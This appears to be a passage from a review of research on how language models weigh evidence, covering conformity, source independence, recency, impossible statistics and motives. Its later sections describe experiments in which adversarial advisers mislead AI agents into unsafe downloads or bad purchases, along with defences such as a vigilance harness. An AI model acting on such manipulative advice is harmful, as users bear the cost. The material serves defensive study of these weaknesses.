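A model's size did not predict how often it adopted other models' wrong answers, but on MMLU and GPQA, less accurate models did so more often. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between average accuracy and the rate of switching was −0.92. This pattern is partly sensible, because a model should change its answer more readily when it is less likely to be right. Some of the correct answers were also lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at those that models had kept after seeing one other model's wrong answer, which were less likely to be guesses. When four other models were wrong, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

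Models were also influenced by group labels that had nothing to do with accuracy. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4% if the participants were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect.

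The most recent commercial models also follow a group, at least when its answer is plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked six models to fill the gap in ten sentences, 100 times each. The models were GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. The study then gave each model a choice between two words and told it that other participants had all chosen its less preferred word.

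If the model sometimes used that word itself, one participant raised the word's share of the answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A word the model had never used gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite word, and none if it was distant in meaning.

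These shifts need not be mistakes, because several words can fit a sentence and other people's choices are a reasonable hint about which one is expected. The lack of movement towards distant words is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. If a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 10,000, a consensus that multiplies its odds by 50 raises it to only 0.5%, and the word would often not appear in 100 trials. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that an attacker could lead a model away from its answer in small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

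### Resisting wrong groups without ignoring right ones

Most proposed remedies aim to make models keep their answers. Weng and colleagues tried telling models to think independently and asking them to recheck their answers. With rechecking, the share of right answers that Llama 3 70B abandoned under the influence of previously reliable agents fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2 72B's share rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

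Hussain and Nielbo point out that such tests don't measure what happens when the group is right. So they also measured receptiveness, here the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when the others unanimously give the right one. They tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, including the two from BenchForm. Every prompt that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them accept fewer corrections. On MMLU, the request to check again raised the share of right answers kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected by 15.3 points. It would therefore improve accuracy only if models that had the right answer faced a false consensus about twice as often as models that had the wrong answer faced a true one.

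On MMLU questions, reasoning before answering, unlike the other prompts, helped models both keep 7.2 points more of their right answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it improved one but worsened the other, as the other prompts did. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a prompt can only make a model favour its own answer or the group's, whereas a correct derivation gives it new evidence about which is right. Models can often derive answers to school mathematics questions, but not facts such as a person's date of birth.

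### When a majority deserves belief

When a model can't check an answer itself, following the majority of its sources may be its best option. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority is reliable on a question with two possible answers. If the sources err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of sources grows. If each is right less than half the time, adding sources makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

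Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examine what a user can infer from the vote itself. When both answers start out equally likely and every adviser has accuracy p, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead:

odds = (p / (1 − p))^lead

With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average. If they split 8 to 6, the probability is only 84.5%, the same as for two advisers who agree. A reader told only that "most sources agree" can't tell how narrow the majority is. But some dissent is normal even among very accurate advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest on 61% of questions, although the majority is almost never wrong.

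Complete agreement can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose ten sources, each 70% accurate, endorse a yes-or-no claim that starts at 50%. If they are certainly independent, the odds that it is true are about 4,800 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten repeat a single source. The odds become

(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰) = 2.7

which is a probability of 73%, barely above the 70% that one source would give. Three agreeing sources under the same suspicion would give 84%. Ten are less convincing than three because ten independent sources of this quality would seldom all agree, so their agreement suggests copying.

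For this reason, a model that stops responding to additional participants may be behaving sensibly. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, the average shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then hardly changed between five and ten. A reader who suspected that the participants had influenced one another might respond the same way, but the result does not show that the models reasoned like this.

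### What a model would need to know about origins

To judge whether sources are independent, a model needs information about how each one got the claim in question. Liu and colleagues note that two articles can take one figure from the same measurement and still contain independent evidence on another point. A single label for each website is therefore too coarse. More useful information would include who made the original observation, when each page appeared, which pages cite or reproduce others, and whether a publisher checks what it repeats.

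The wording of reports does not always show which ones share an origin. If two witnesses write the same sentence saying that a road was closed at noon, they may have written it independently, or one may have copied the other. Liu and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the text can always group reports correctly if the same text could have arisen from different origins.

Past answers offer indirect evidence of whether sources are independent. Ten independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time should all agree on only about 11% of equally hard yes-or-no questions. Sasahara and colleagues suggest looking for groups that disagree less than such a calculation predicts, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy. This could reveal that several models share blind spots, which is likely when they learned from similar data. However, the method requires answers to many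 questions, and a search assistant often has only a handful of pages about a single question.

Software can also group pages by similarity, but it may miss pages that share a source or merge pages that are independent. In Liu and colleagues' marketing test, two standard text-matching methods missed every group of differently worded texts from the same brief. A method that compares meaning found them, though the texts followed fixed templates, which made this easier. On the open web, two laboratories that independently reach the same result will also publish pages with similar meanings, and software that merges those pages would discard the independent confirmation.

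## Relevance, style and the look of rigour

Suppose a model receives two independent web pages about whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. One may describe a large study while the other only gives an opinion. But a page can also seem convincing because it is fluent, recent or full of precise figures. Researchers test what models respond to by changing how a claim is presented while keeping its substance the same.

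### Relevance before references

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test with real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, searched Google for pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage from each page. They then gave a model one passage for yes and one for no, and told it to answer from the text alone. A passage's win rate is how often the model's answer agreed with it. They tested five models from 2023, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

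In every model except GPT-4, passages that closely matched the question's meaning won more often. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues also had a language model edit the passages, for example by adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral. These edits had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. But adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

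The researchers conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people value. The first claim is well supported, since the opening line gave no reason to believe the passage. Ignoring the references is harder to fault, because a language model added them afterwards, so they did not show that the page's author had consulted anything.

Models still have good reason to consider relevance. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that passages mentioning the person or thing in the question shifted models' answers significantly more than passages that did not. This held for 83% to 100% of 122 queries, depending on the model and the type of question. A careful reader would also ignore a passage about something else, but would not believe a passage merely because it was on topic.

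### Fluency, tone, machine-written text and dates

Wan and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the wording. Llama 2 slightly favoured predictable passages, and fluency had little effect on the other models too. Making a passage sound more confident did not make it more persuasive. Tone may matter more when a source gives no reasons. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiment, a hedged suggestion influenced open models less than one labelled as verified.

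It is less clear whether models favour machine-written text, and Wan and colleagues leave the question open. When they had a model rewrite whole passages in more objective or technical language, the tested models' answers did not agree with those passages more often. This is weak evidence against a strong preference, though the rewriting may also have removed useful details. Xie and colleagues found that passages written by ChatGPT persuaded models, but those passages were also more coherent than the altered ones they replaced. A direct test would compare human and machine versions that contain the same facts.

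The evidence on dates is stronger. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages from two standard search collections, then had seven models rank the passages. All seven, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, moved passages with later dates up the ranking. The average year of the top ten results rose by up to 4.78 years, and some passages moved by up to 95 places. When models compared two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average. The effect was smaller in larger models.

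A recent date is a good reason to prefer a page when the question is who holds an office, but not when the question is when a war ended. These averages do not show whether the models made that distinction.

### Four colleagues and an impossible statistic

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models respond to the quality of statistics or only to their presence. Models read a workplace message thread in which four sources give different values for the same number, then made their own estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A partner puts it at 85%, a bank at 82% and another company at 80%, but an analyst puts it at 49%. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

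The researchers kept the analyst's estimate the same and varied how he supported it.

| Support for the estimate | Example from the investment scenario |
|---|---|
| None | He ran his own model of customer losses |
| Suitable method | He used 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts |
| Suitable method, possible statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% |
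| Unsuitable method | He applied a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" to a cohort baseline |
| Unsuitable method, with a statistic | The same, with an R² of 0.89 |

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate could be off because of sampling. For 2,400 accounts, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval should be about

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) = 0.020

or 2 percentage points. An interval that extends only 0.03 points either side would require more than 10 million accounts.

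Pradhan and Goley's Source Preference Index measures how much a model relies on the analyst. It is a weight-of-advice measure that takes the other sources' average as the starting point. The other three sources average 82.3%, so a model that answers 60% has moved two thirds of the way to the analyst's figure and has an index of 0.67. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 and GPT-5.4. The researchers also varied who agreed with the analyst, the partner's seniority and whether sources disclosed an interest. They ran 138,240 trials for each model, and more than a million in total with further runs on variants.

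When the analyst appeared alone, describing a suitable method and giving possible statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. Possible statistics added influence beyond that of the method alone, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should have added none.

Describing an unsuitable method influenced the models' estimates hardly more than making a bare claim, so technical vocabulary alone was not enough to move them. But the descriptions of unsuitable methods were also shorter and gave less detail about the data than those of suitable methods. The models may have responded to that detail without judging whether the method suited the task.

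### Noticing a flaw and relying on the source anyway

The researchers also gave each model the analyst's message by itself and asked it to look for statistical problems. All six models identified the impossible confidence interval in at least 95% of their reviews. Opus calculated that the interval was 50 to 60 times too narrow.

The models seldom raised the problem in the thread. Five of them showed their written reasoning, and Pradhan and Goley had another model examine it. In that reasoning, the five models questioned the impossible statistics in 12% to 29% of investment trials and in no more than about 6% of trials in the other scenarios.

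Models often relied on the analyst even after pointing out the flaw. In one trial, Sonnet called the narrow interval suspicious and wrote that "something seems off", but it still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated retention at 52% to 55%, far below the other sources' average of about 82%. When the models questioned the statistics in this scenario, Sonnet still endorsed the analyst 48% of the time and Opus 65%.

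It was reasonable for the model to rely on the analyst somewhat, because he was the only source who explained where his number came from. But a model that distrusts his statistics should rely on him no more than if he had given none, and perhaps less, since the error suggests carelessness or dishonesty.

The isolated reviews also make the models look more discerning than they are. All six models criticised every valid claim too, so the reviews show that they can name a flaw when told to look for one, but not that they can reliably tell good statistics from bad.

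### What the internal probes found

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. A probe tests whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information. Pradhan and Goley averaged the numbers that Qwen and OLMo produced for threads with suitable methods, did the same for unsuitable methods, and used the difference between the averages to classify other threads. They built each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by recognising one scenario's wording. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

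The probe for suitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A similar probe for whether statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the scores for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models lose information about whether the statistics are valid when combining several sources.

The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. The scores for isolated messages also count a probe as successful if it is consistently wrong. For example, a probe built on the investment scenario mislabelled most of the public health statistics. The models therefore did not seem to have a general representation of validity even when they read the message alone. Within the investment threads, a probe on OLMo separated possible from impossible intervals almost perfectly (0.995), so information about the interval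 was still present, although the probe may only have recognised the extra digits.

In another experiment, the researchers disrupted Qwen's internal representation of the analyst's supporting text, then restored it layer by layer. The text strongly influenced the estimate when the analyst stood alone, whether or not his statistics were possible, but had little influence when most of the other sources agreed with him. This experiment skipped the model's written reasoning, and Qwen relied on the analyst less than any other model did.

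Pradhan and Goley suggest that training does little to teach models to check numbers, because the statistics in published text are usually consistent. They also tested OLMo at four stages of post-training. The difference in its reliance on suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference in its reliance on possible and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Warnings and checklists

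The researchers then tried three additions to the instructions. The first, a general request to evaluate the sources critically, had little effect. The second told models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample, and told models to give less weight to sources that failed. The table shows the index for impossible statistics, then for possible ones.

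| Model | Usual instructions | Told to verify | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

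Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts made the models more sceptical in general instead of better at telling good evidence from bad. The instruction to verify lowered every model's reliance on valid evidence. A likely reason is that models told to look for flaws also find them in good evidence, as they did in the isolated reviews.

That conclusion is too strong for the checklist. In all six models, the checklist widened the gap between reliance on possible and impossible statistics, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22, while its reliance on possible ones fell by only 0.04. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo relied more on valid evidence than before, which general scepticism would not explain. The checklist improved discernment, as asking for a reliability rating first did with news sites, but it also reduced Opus and Sonnet's trust in good evidence.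 It is also unrealistic, because a developer would have to know in advance which flaws to list.

### How far the three scenarios generalise

The 74% figure combines scenarios with very different results. Pradhan and Goley also report how much of the four sources' combined influence on the estimate came from the analyst, including in cases where he doesn't stand alone. If the sources had equal influence, his share would be 25%. The table averages his share over the six models.

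| Scenario | Flaw named in isolation | Method only | Possible statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

Impossible statistics added little in the investment scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see. They added nothing for Opus and Sonnet, and Pradhan and Goley say the same would be true of a rational reader.

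The advertising flaw is debatable. The analyst reports an experiment in 14 regions with a p-value of 0.00003. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance. If seven regions saw the adverts, there are 3,432 ways to choose them, so a test that compares the result with every possible choice cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst doesn't say which test he used. He estimates the return at 4.2 times the spending, with an interval of 3.1 to 5.3, and an ordinary t-test across the 14 regions would turn those figures into a p-value of roughly 0.00004 against breaking even. A model that accepts his p-value may therefore not have missed a flaw.

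The public health scenario gives the best support for the researchers' claim. The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which is very implausible, if not strictly impossible, because measurement error should limit it to about 0.75. Five of the six models named the problem in at least 75% of isolated reviews, yet all six gave the analyst more influence when he reported this figure than when he reported a realistic one.

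Pradhan and Goley also found that anchoring, where a model drifts towards a precise number without finding its source credible, could not explain all of the analyst's influence. His bare claim contained the same estimate but had little influence. When the researchers asked models to name the most credible source without estimating anything, the models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases if he gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% if he made a bare claim.

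But most of that credibility came from his method, since models chose him in 62% to 98% of cases when he gave no statistics. In the investment scenario, Opus chose him 94% of the time with the method alone and 52% with the impossible interval. The share of cases in which it named him the least trustworthy source rose from zero to 31%. The impossible interval clearly made him less credible to Opus there, though this did not always show in its estimates.

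Pradhan and Goley base their comparison with people on other experiments. They cite evidence that meaningless equations impress non-experts and that irrelevant neuroscience makes poor explanations more convincing. They also say that precision stops impressing people when it is recognisably impossible, but still sways models. They did not test any people with the threads, so it is unclear whether a busy colleague would do better than the models.

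### Scientific results in a common format

If every piece of evidence has the same format, style cannot explain why a model trusts one more than another. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used published biology to build a test with evidence in a uniform format. In one type of question, the model judges whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line. It is given up to 16 results from related experiments, with details such as the size and statistical significance of each effect. The researchers track how the model's stated probability changes as they add results.

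On average, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. These models therefore respond to what the evidence shows, but they overreact to it. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope that compares each change in a model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justify. A slope of 1 is correct, and a lower one means overreaction. Qwen3 30B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied its odds by 10, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.35. The slopes for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were higher, but still below 1.

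Models also differed from biologists on which results mattered. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across the genome than to measurements of specific genes. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but their probabilities were not significantly more accurate overall than always answering 50%. Training Qwen3 with rewards for accurate probabilities raised its slope to 0.89. That training requires known outcomes, which contested questions on the web often lack.

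### Judging which document is current

A document can also look authoritative after a newer one has replaced it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models notice this, using 48 internet technical standards and their replacements. Four models checked answers to questions about which document specified a protocol on a given date. Some answers wrongly cited a standard after its replacement had appeared. Correct answers cited the same standard for an earlier date, or cited an older standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced. A model that preferred recent documents would reject all of these answers, including the correct ones.

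The models caught 31 to 46 of the 48 errors using the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. They wrongly rejected at most 3 of the 48 correct answers with earlier dates, so they were not just favouring new documents. They also rejected 6 to 9 of the 48 answers that cited amended standards. In all of those cases, the two documents had nearly identical titles, which suggests that the models took similar titles as a sign that one document had replaced the other, as is often true of these standards.

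Shah and colleagues then removed half the entries from an official-looking record of document replacements and added a line from it. Where an entry was missing, the record listed the replaced document as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught.

| Model | Documents only | With the record | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
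|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than without it. Changing the line to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not restore their performance. The warning restored most of the lost performance in every model except Gemma, though Claude's improvement was not statistically conclusive with so few cases. But the warning also brought back false alarms. With the record alone, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had accepted all 48 answers that cited amended standards, but with the warning they rejected 6 and 8 respectively. They seem to have gone back to judging from the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

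Following the record may have been reasonable. From the documents alone, Gemini flagged 43 of the 48 replaced standards and 6 of the 48 amended ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 7. Suppose half of the older standards that answers cite have been replaced. If the record lists a flagged standard as in force, the probability that it has been replaced is only 13% if the record misses 2% of replacements, but 78% if it misses half, as it did here. The models were warned that replacements might be missing, but not how many.

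## Motives and conflicts of interest

An adviser who knows the right answer may still give a wrong one if she gains from it. Joan, the seller who calls every one of her prints genuine, is an extreme case. With most advisers who have something to gain, the listener has to estimate how likely it is that the incentive determined what they said.

### What a commission does to a recommendation

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a laptop will suit her. Two advisers both recommend it, and each can judge laptops correctly 90% of the time. One has nothing to gain. The other earns a commission, and the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that he would recommend the laptop whatever he thought of it. If s is that chance and r is the adviser's accuracy, then

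likelihood ratio = (s + (1 − s)r) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − r))

For the unpaid adviser, s is 0 and the ratio is 9, so the buyer should raise her estimate to 90%. For the paid adviser, the ratio is 0.96/0.64, or 1.5, so she should raise her estimate only to 60%. Even a 10% chance that an adviser is just selling would cut the ratio from 9 to 4.8.

Greater expertise can't make up for the bias from the commission. If the paid adviser judged laptops perfectly, the ratio would be 1/s, or 1.67, and the buyer's estimate would rise only to 62.5%. She therefore needs to estimate his accuracy and his intent separately. But if he advises against the laptop, she should believe him as much as the unpaid adviser, because the commission gives him no reason to discourage the purchase.

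The paid adviser can't solve the problem by saying he is honest, since a dishonest adviser would say the same. Economists call such costless statements cheap talk. As *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) notes, the standard model, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, describes an informed but biased speaker and an uninformed listener. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Claims about a speaker carry little information when his interests may differ from the listener's, but the listener can still judge any content she can check.

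### A benchmark for judging motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a rational listener from psychology. This listener assumes that the speaker values each outcome at

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). The speaker tends to say whatever would lead a trusting listener to an outcome with a high joint reward. The rational listener knows this and works backwards from the recommendation to how good the option probably is.

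For example, suppose buying a good product is worth 1 to the listener, buying a bad one is worth −1, and a commission is worth 2 to the speaker. The speaker knows whether the product is good and either recommends it or stays silent. The odds of a recommendation are e^(2 × joint reward) to 1. The table shows the probability that a recommended product is good, if that probability was 50% beforehand.

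| Speaker | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.9) | 86% | 82% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 60% | 51% |

The commission hardly weakens the friend's recommendation but makes the stranger's almost worthless. A listener who discounted every paid recommendation by the same amount would trust the friend too little or the stranger too much.

### Controlled tests

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to give them. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. The second player's picture was harder but had the same answer. After making a first guess, the second player either received a number that the first player offered as advice or "spied" the first player's actual answer.

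Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards another player's spied answers than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. But reasoning step by step made the models easier to influence in general. When they reasoned this way, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of the four combinations of model and type of information. People moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers.

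In the second experiment, speakers recommended an option in finance, property or medicine. Each speaker was one of four characters, from a stranger to a lover, and stood to gain one of four amounts, from nothing to $1,000. The language models rated how good the option was, how trustworthy each character was and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues put the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the language models' ratings of the option.

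| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The large models without built-in reasoning did best. DeepSeek-R1 had a low average, but its results differed sharply between roles. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it.

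These correlations show that the best models combine trust and incentives in roughly the right pattern, but not that their judgments shift by the right amount. A model whose judgments always shifted half as far as they should would still have a perfect correlation. The experiment also asked about all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made the task easier because the differences in their motives were obvious.

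### Real sponsorships

The third experiment used transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. In separate conversations, three models rated the product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much the channel cared about its viewers' wellbeing. The table gives each model's correlation with the rational model, averaged over the prompts. For the last column, Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives.

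| Model | Controlled test | Sponsorships | Sponsorships with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The reminder helped, but even a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the product ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that other details in the transcripts distract the language models from the speaker's motives. They found that the models' ratings fitted the rational model better for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest, which supports this explanation.

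Part of the drop may come from differences between the advertised products. In the controlled test, the speakers in each setting recommended the same kind of option, and only their motives differed. The YouTube channels advertised different products, and a model could reasonably rate one higher because the speaker described useful features. Longer transcripts contain more of this information, which fits the result for length. All the channels also had a sponsor, so their incentives probably varied less, which would lower the correlations. The low correlations therefore don't show that models believed the adverts. Testing that would require showing models the same transcript with and without the information that a company had paid for it.

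### Advisers who try to mislead

Rating a product carries no risk, but an agent (a model that takes actions for a user) can install a virus or buy a fake. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to advisers that secretly try to make them fail. The first version of the study used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. One model played while another, which had a planning program to find the solution, gave it hints meant either to help or to mislead.

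The researchers score vigilance by adding a point when the player solves a puzzle because of good advice or despite bad advice, and subtracting a point when it fails because of bad advice or despite good advice. They exclude cases in which the player already did what the adviser wanted when it played alone, then divide the total by the number of remaining cases, which gives a score from −1 to 1.

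| Model | Solved alone | Success at misleading others | Vigilance | Vigilance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.55 | −0.42 | −0.06 |

Grok could solve almost every puzzle alone, yet it often failed because it followed misleading hints. Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at a task, skill at persuasion and vigilance are separate abilities. There is good evidence that task skill and vigilance are separate, because GPT-5 and Grok were almost equally skilled but had the highest and lowest vigilance, respectively. The evidence that persuasion and vigilance are separate is weaker, because the models ranked similarly on both and five models are too few to settle the question. Claude's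 low score for misleading others also partly reflects reluctance, since it sometimes gave helpful hints when told to mislead.

The vigilance score depends on puzzle-solving skill. A player that ignores all advice gets −0.44 if it solves only 28% of puzzles, but a perfect 1 if it can solve every puzzle alone, even though the researchers designed the score so that this strategy would not earn a high one. GPT-5's score therefore shows that it resisted bad advice, but not that it could tell a helpful adviser from a hostile one.

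### Viruses, scams and unsafe code

In October 2026, Robinson and colleagues rewrote the study around three more realistic tasks. An agent had to find a safe download of a video game demo, choose the best second-hand deal, or pick the safest proposed change to a program. An adviser who knew the best choice argued for or against it in a sentence or two. The agent learned from its prompt only that the advice came from another player. In one task, the misleading adviser praised a 1969 Camaro convertible for costing half as much as its rivals, while the helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low.

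The six agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, they succeeded 71% of the time alone, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a misleading one. With the misleading adviser, Gemini succeeded most often, at 47%, and GPT-5.6 Terra least often, at 23%. There were only 4 download tasks and 10 of every other kind, so small differences between the agents mean little, but all six did much worse with the misleading adviser.

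Since the agents knew nothing about the adviser's motives, some trust was reasonable. By these averages, an agent does better with the adviser than without one if more than about 67% of advisers are helpful, assuming that all failures are equally bad. But a virus can do far more harm than a missed bargain, which raises the share of helpful advisers an agent should require.

The agents could also have judged the advice by its content. When the researchers separately asked the models to rate the outcomes advisers argued for, the models gave an average of −0.47 to those favoured by misleading advisers and +0.54 to those favoured by helpful ones. The models could usually recognise a bad choice, but they often made it anyway when an adviser argued for it. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley found that models identified an impossible statistic but still relied on the analyst who reported it.

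Robinson and colleagues used these ratings to build a safeguard they call a vigilance harness. One prompt reduces the advice to the action it recommends, leaving out the arguments. Another has the model score how good that action would be. A Bayesian rule then combines this score with an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone, and determines whether the agent follows the advice. The researchers compared the harness with a plain warning that the adviser might be malicious.

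| Protection | Success with a misleading adviser | Success with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness gave about twice as much protection as the warning, and reduced the benefit of good advice by a similar amount. With the harness and helpful advisers, agents succeeded 74% of the time, only slightly above the 71% they achieved alone, so little of that benefit remains, although the researchers say that the harness keeps it. If half of all advisers were misleading, an agent with the harness would succeed 70% of the time, no better than if it ignored them all. The harness is still useful where an agent can't avoid reading other people's advice.

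Warnings can have other harmful effects. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note that people's reports were "not always accurate" lowered one model's average trust only from 0.83 to 0.77. The note mostly made the model decline to assess the reporter. The rate of declining rose from 34% to 72% when the prompt described the reporter as Black, and from 13% to 37% when it described the reporter as white, so an unjustified gap between the two groups widened from 21 to 35 percentage points.

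### When the model knows about the incentive

Models use an adviser's incentive when the prompt states it plainly and asks about that adviser's recommendation, as in Wu and colleagues' second experiment. The results for sponsorships suggest that an incentive has less effect when the model has to pick it out of a longer text. Small models may be swayed by a source even when the prompt explicitly states its bad intent. In Guo and colleagues' test, they still moved slightly towards a malicious actor's hint.

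Shopping agents react to a disclosed interest. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to choose it. Discounting the sponsored product makes sense if the tag reflects payment rather than quality. The platform's own badge deserves trust only if the platform has no stake in the sale, which an agent can't tell from the badge alone.

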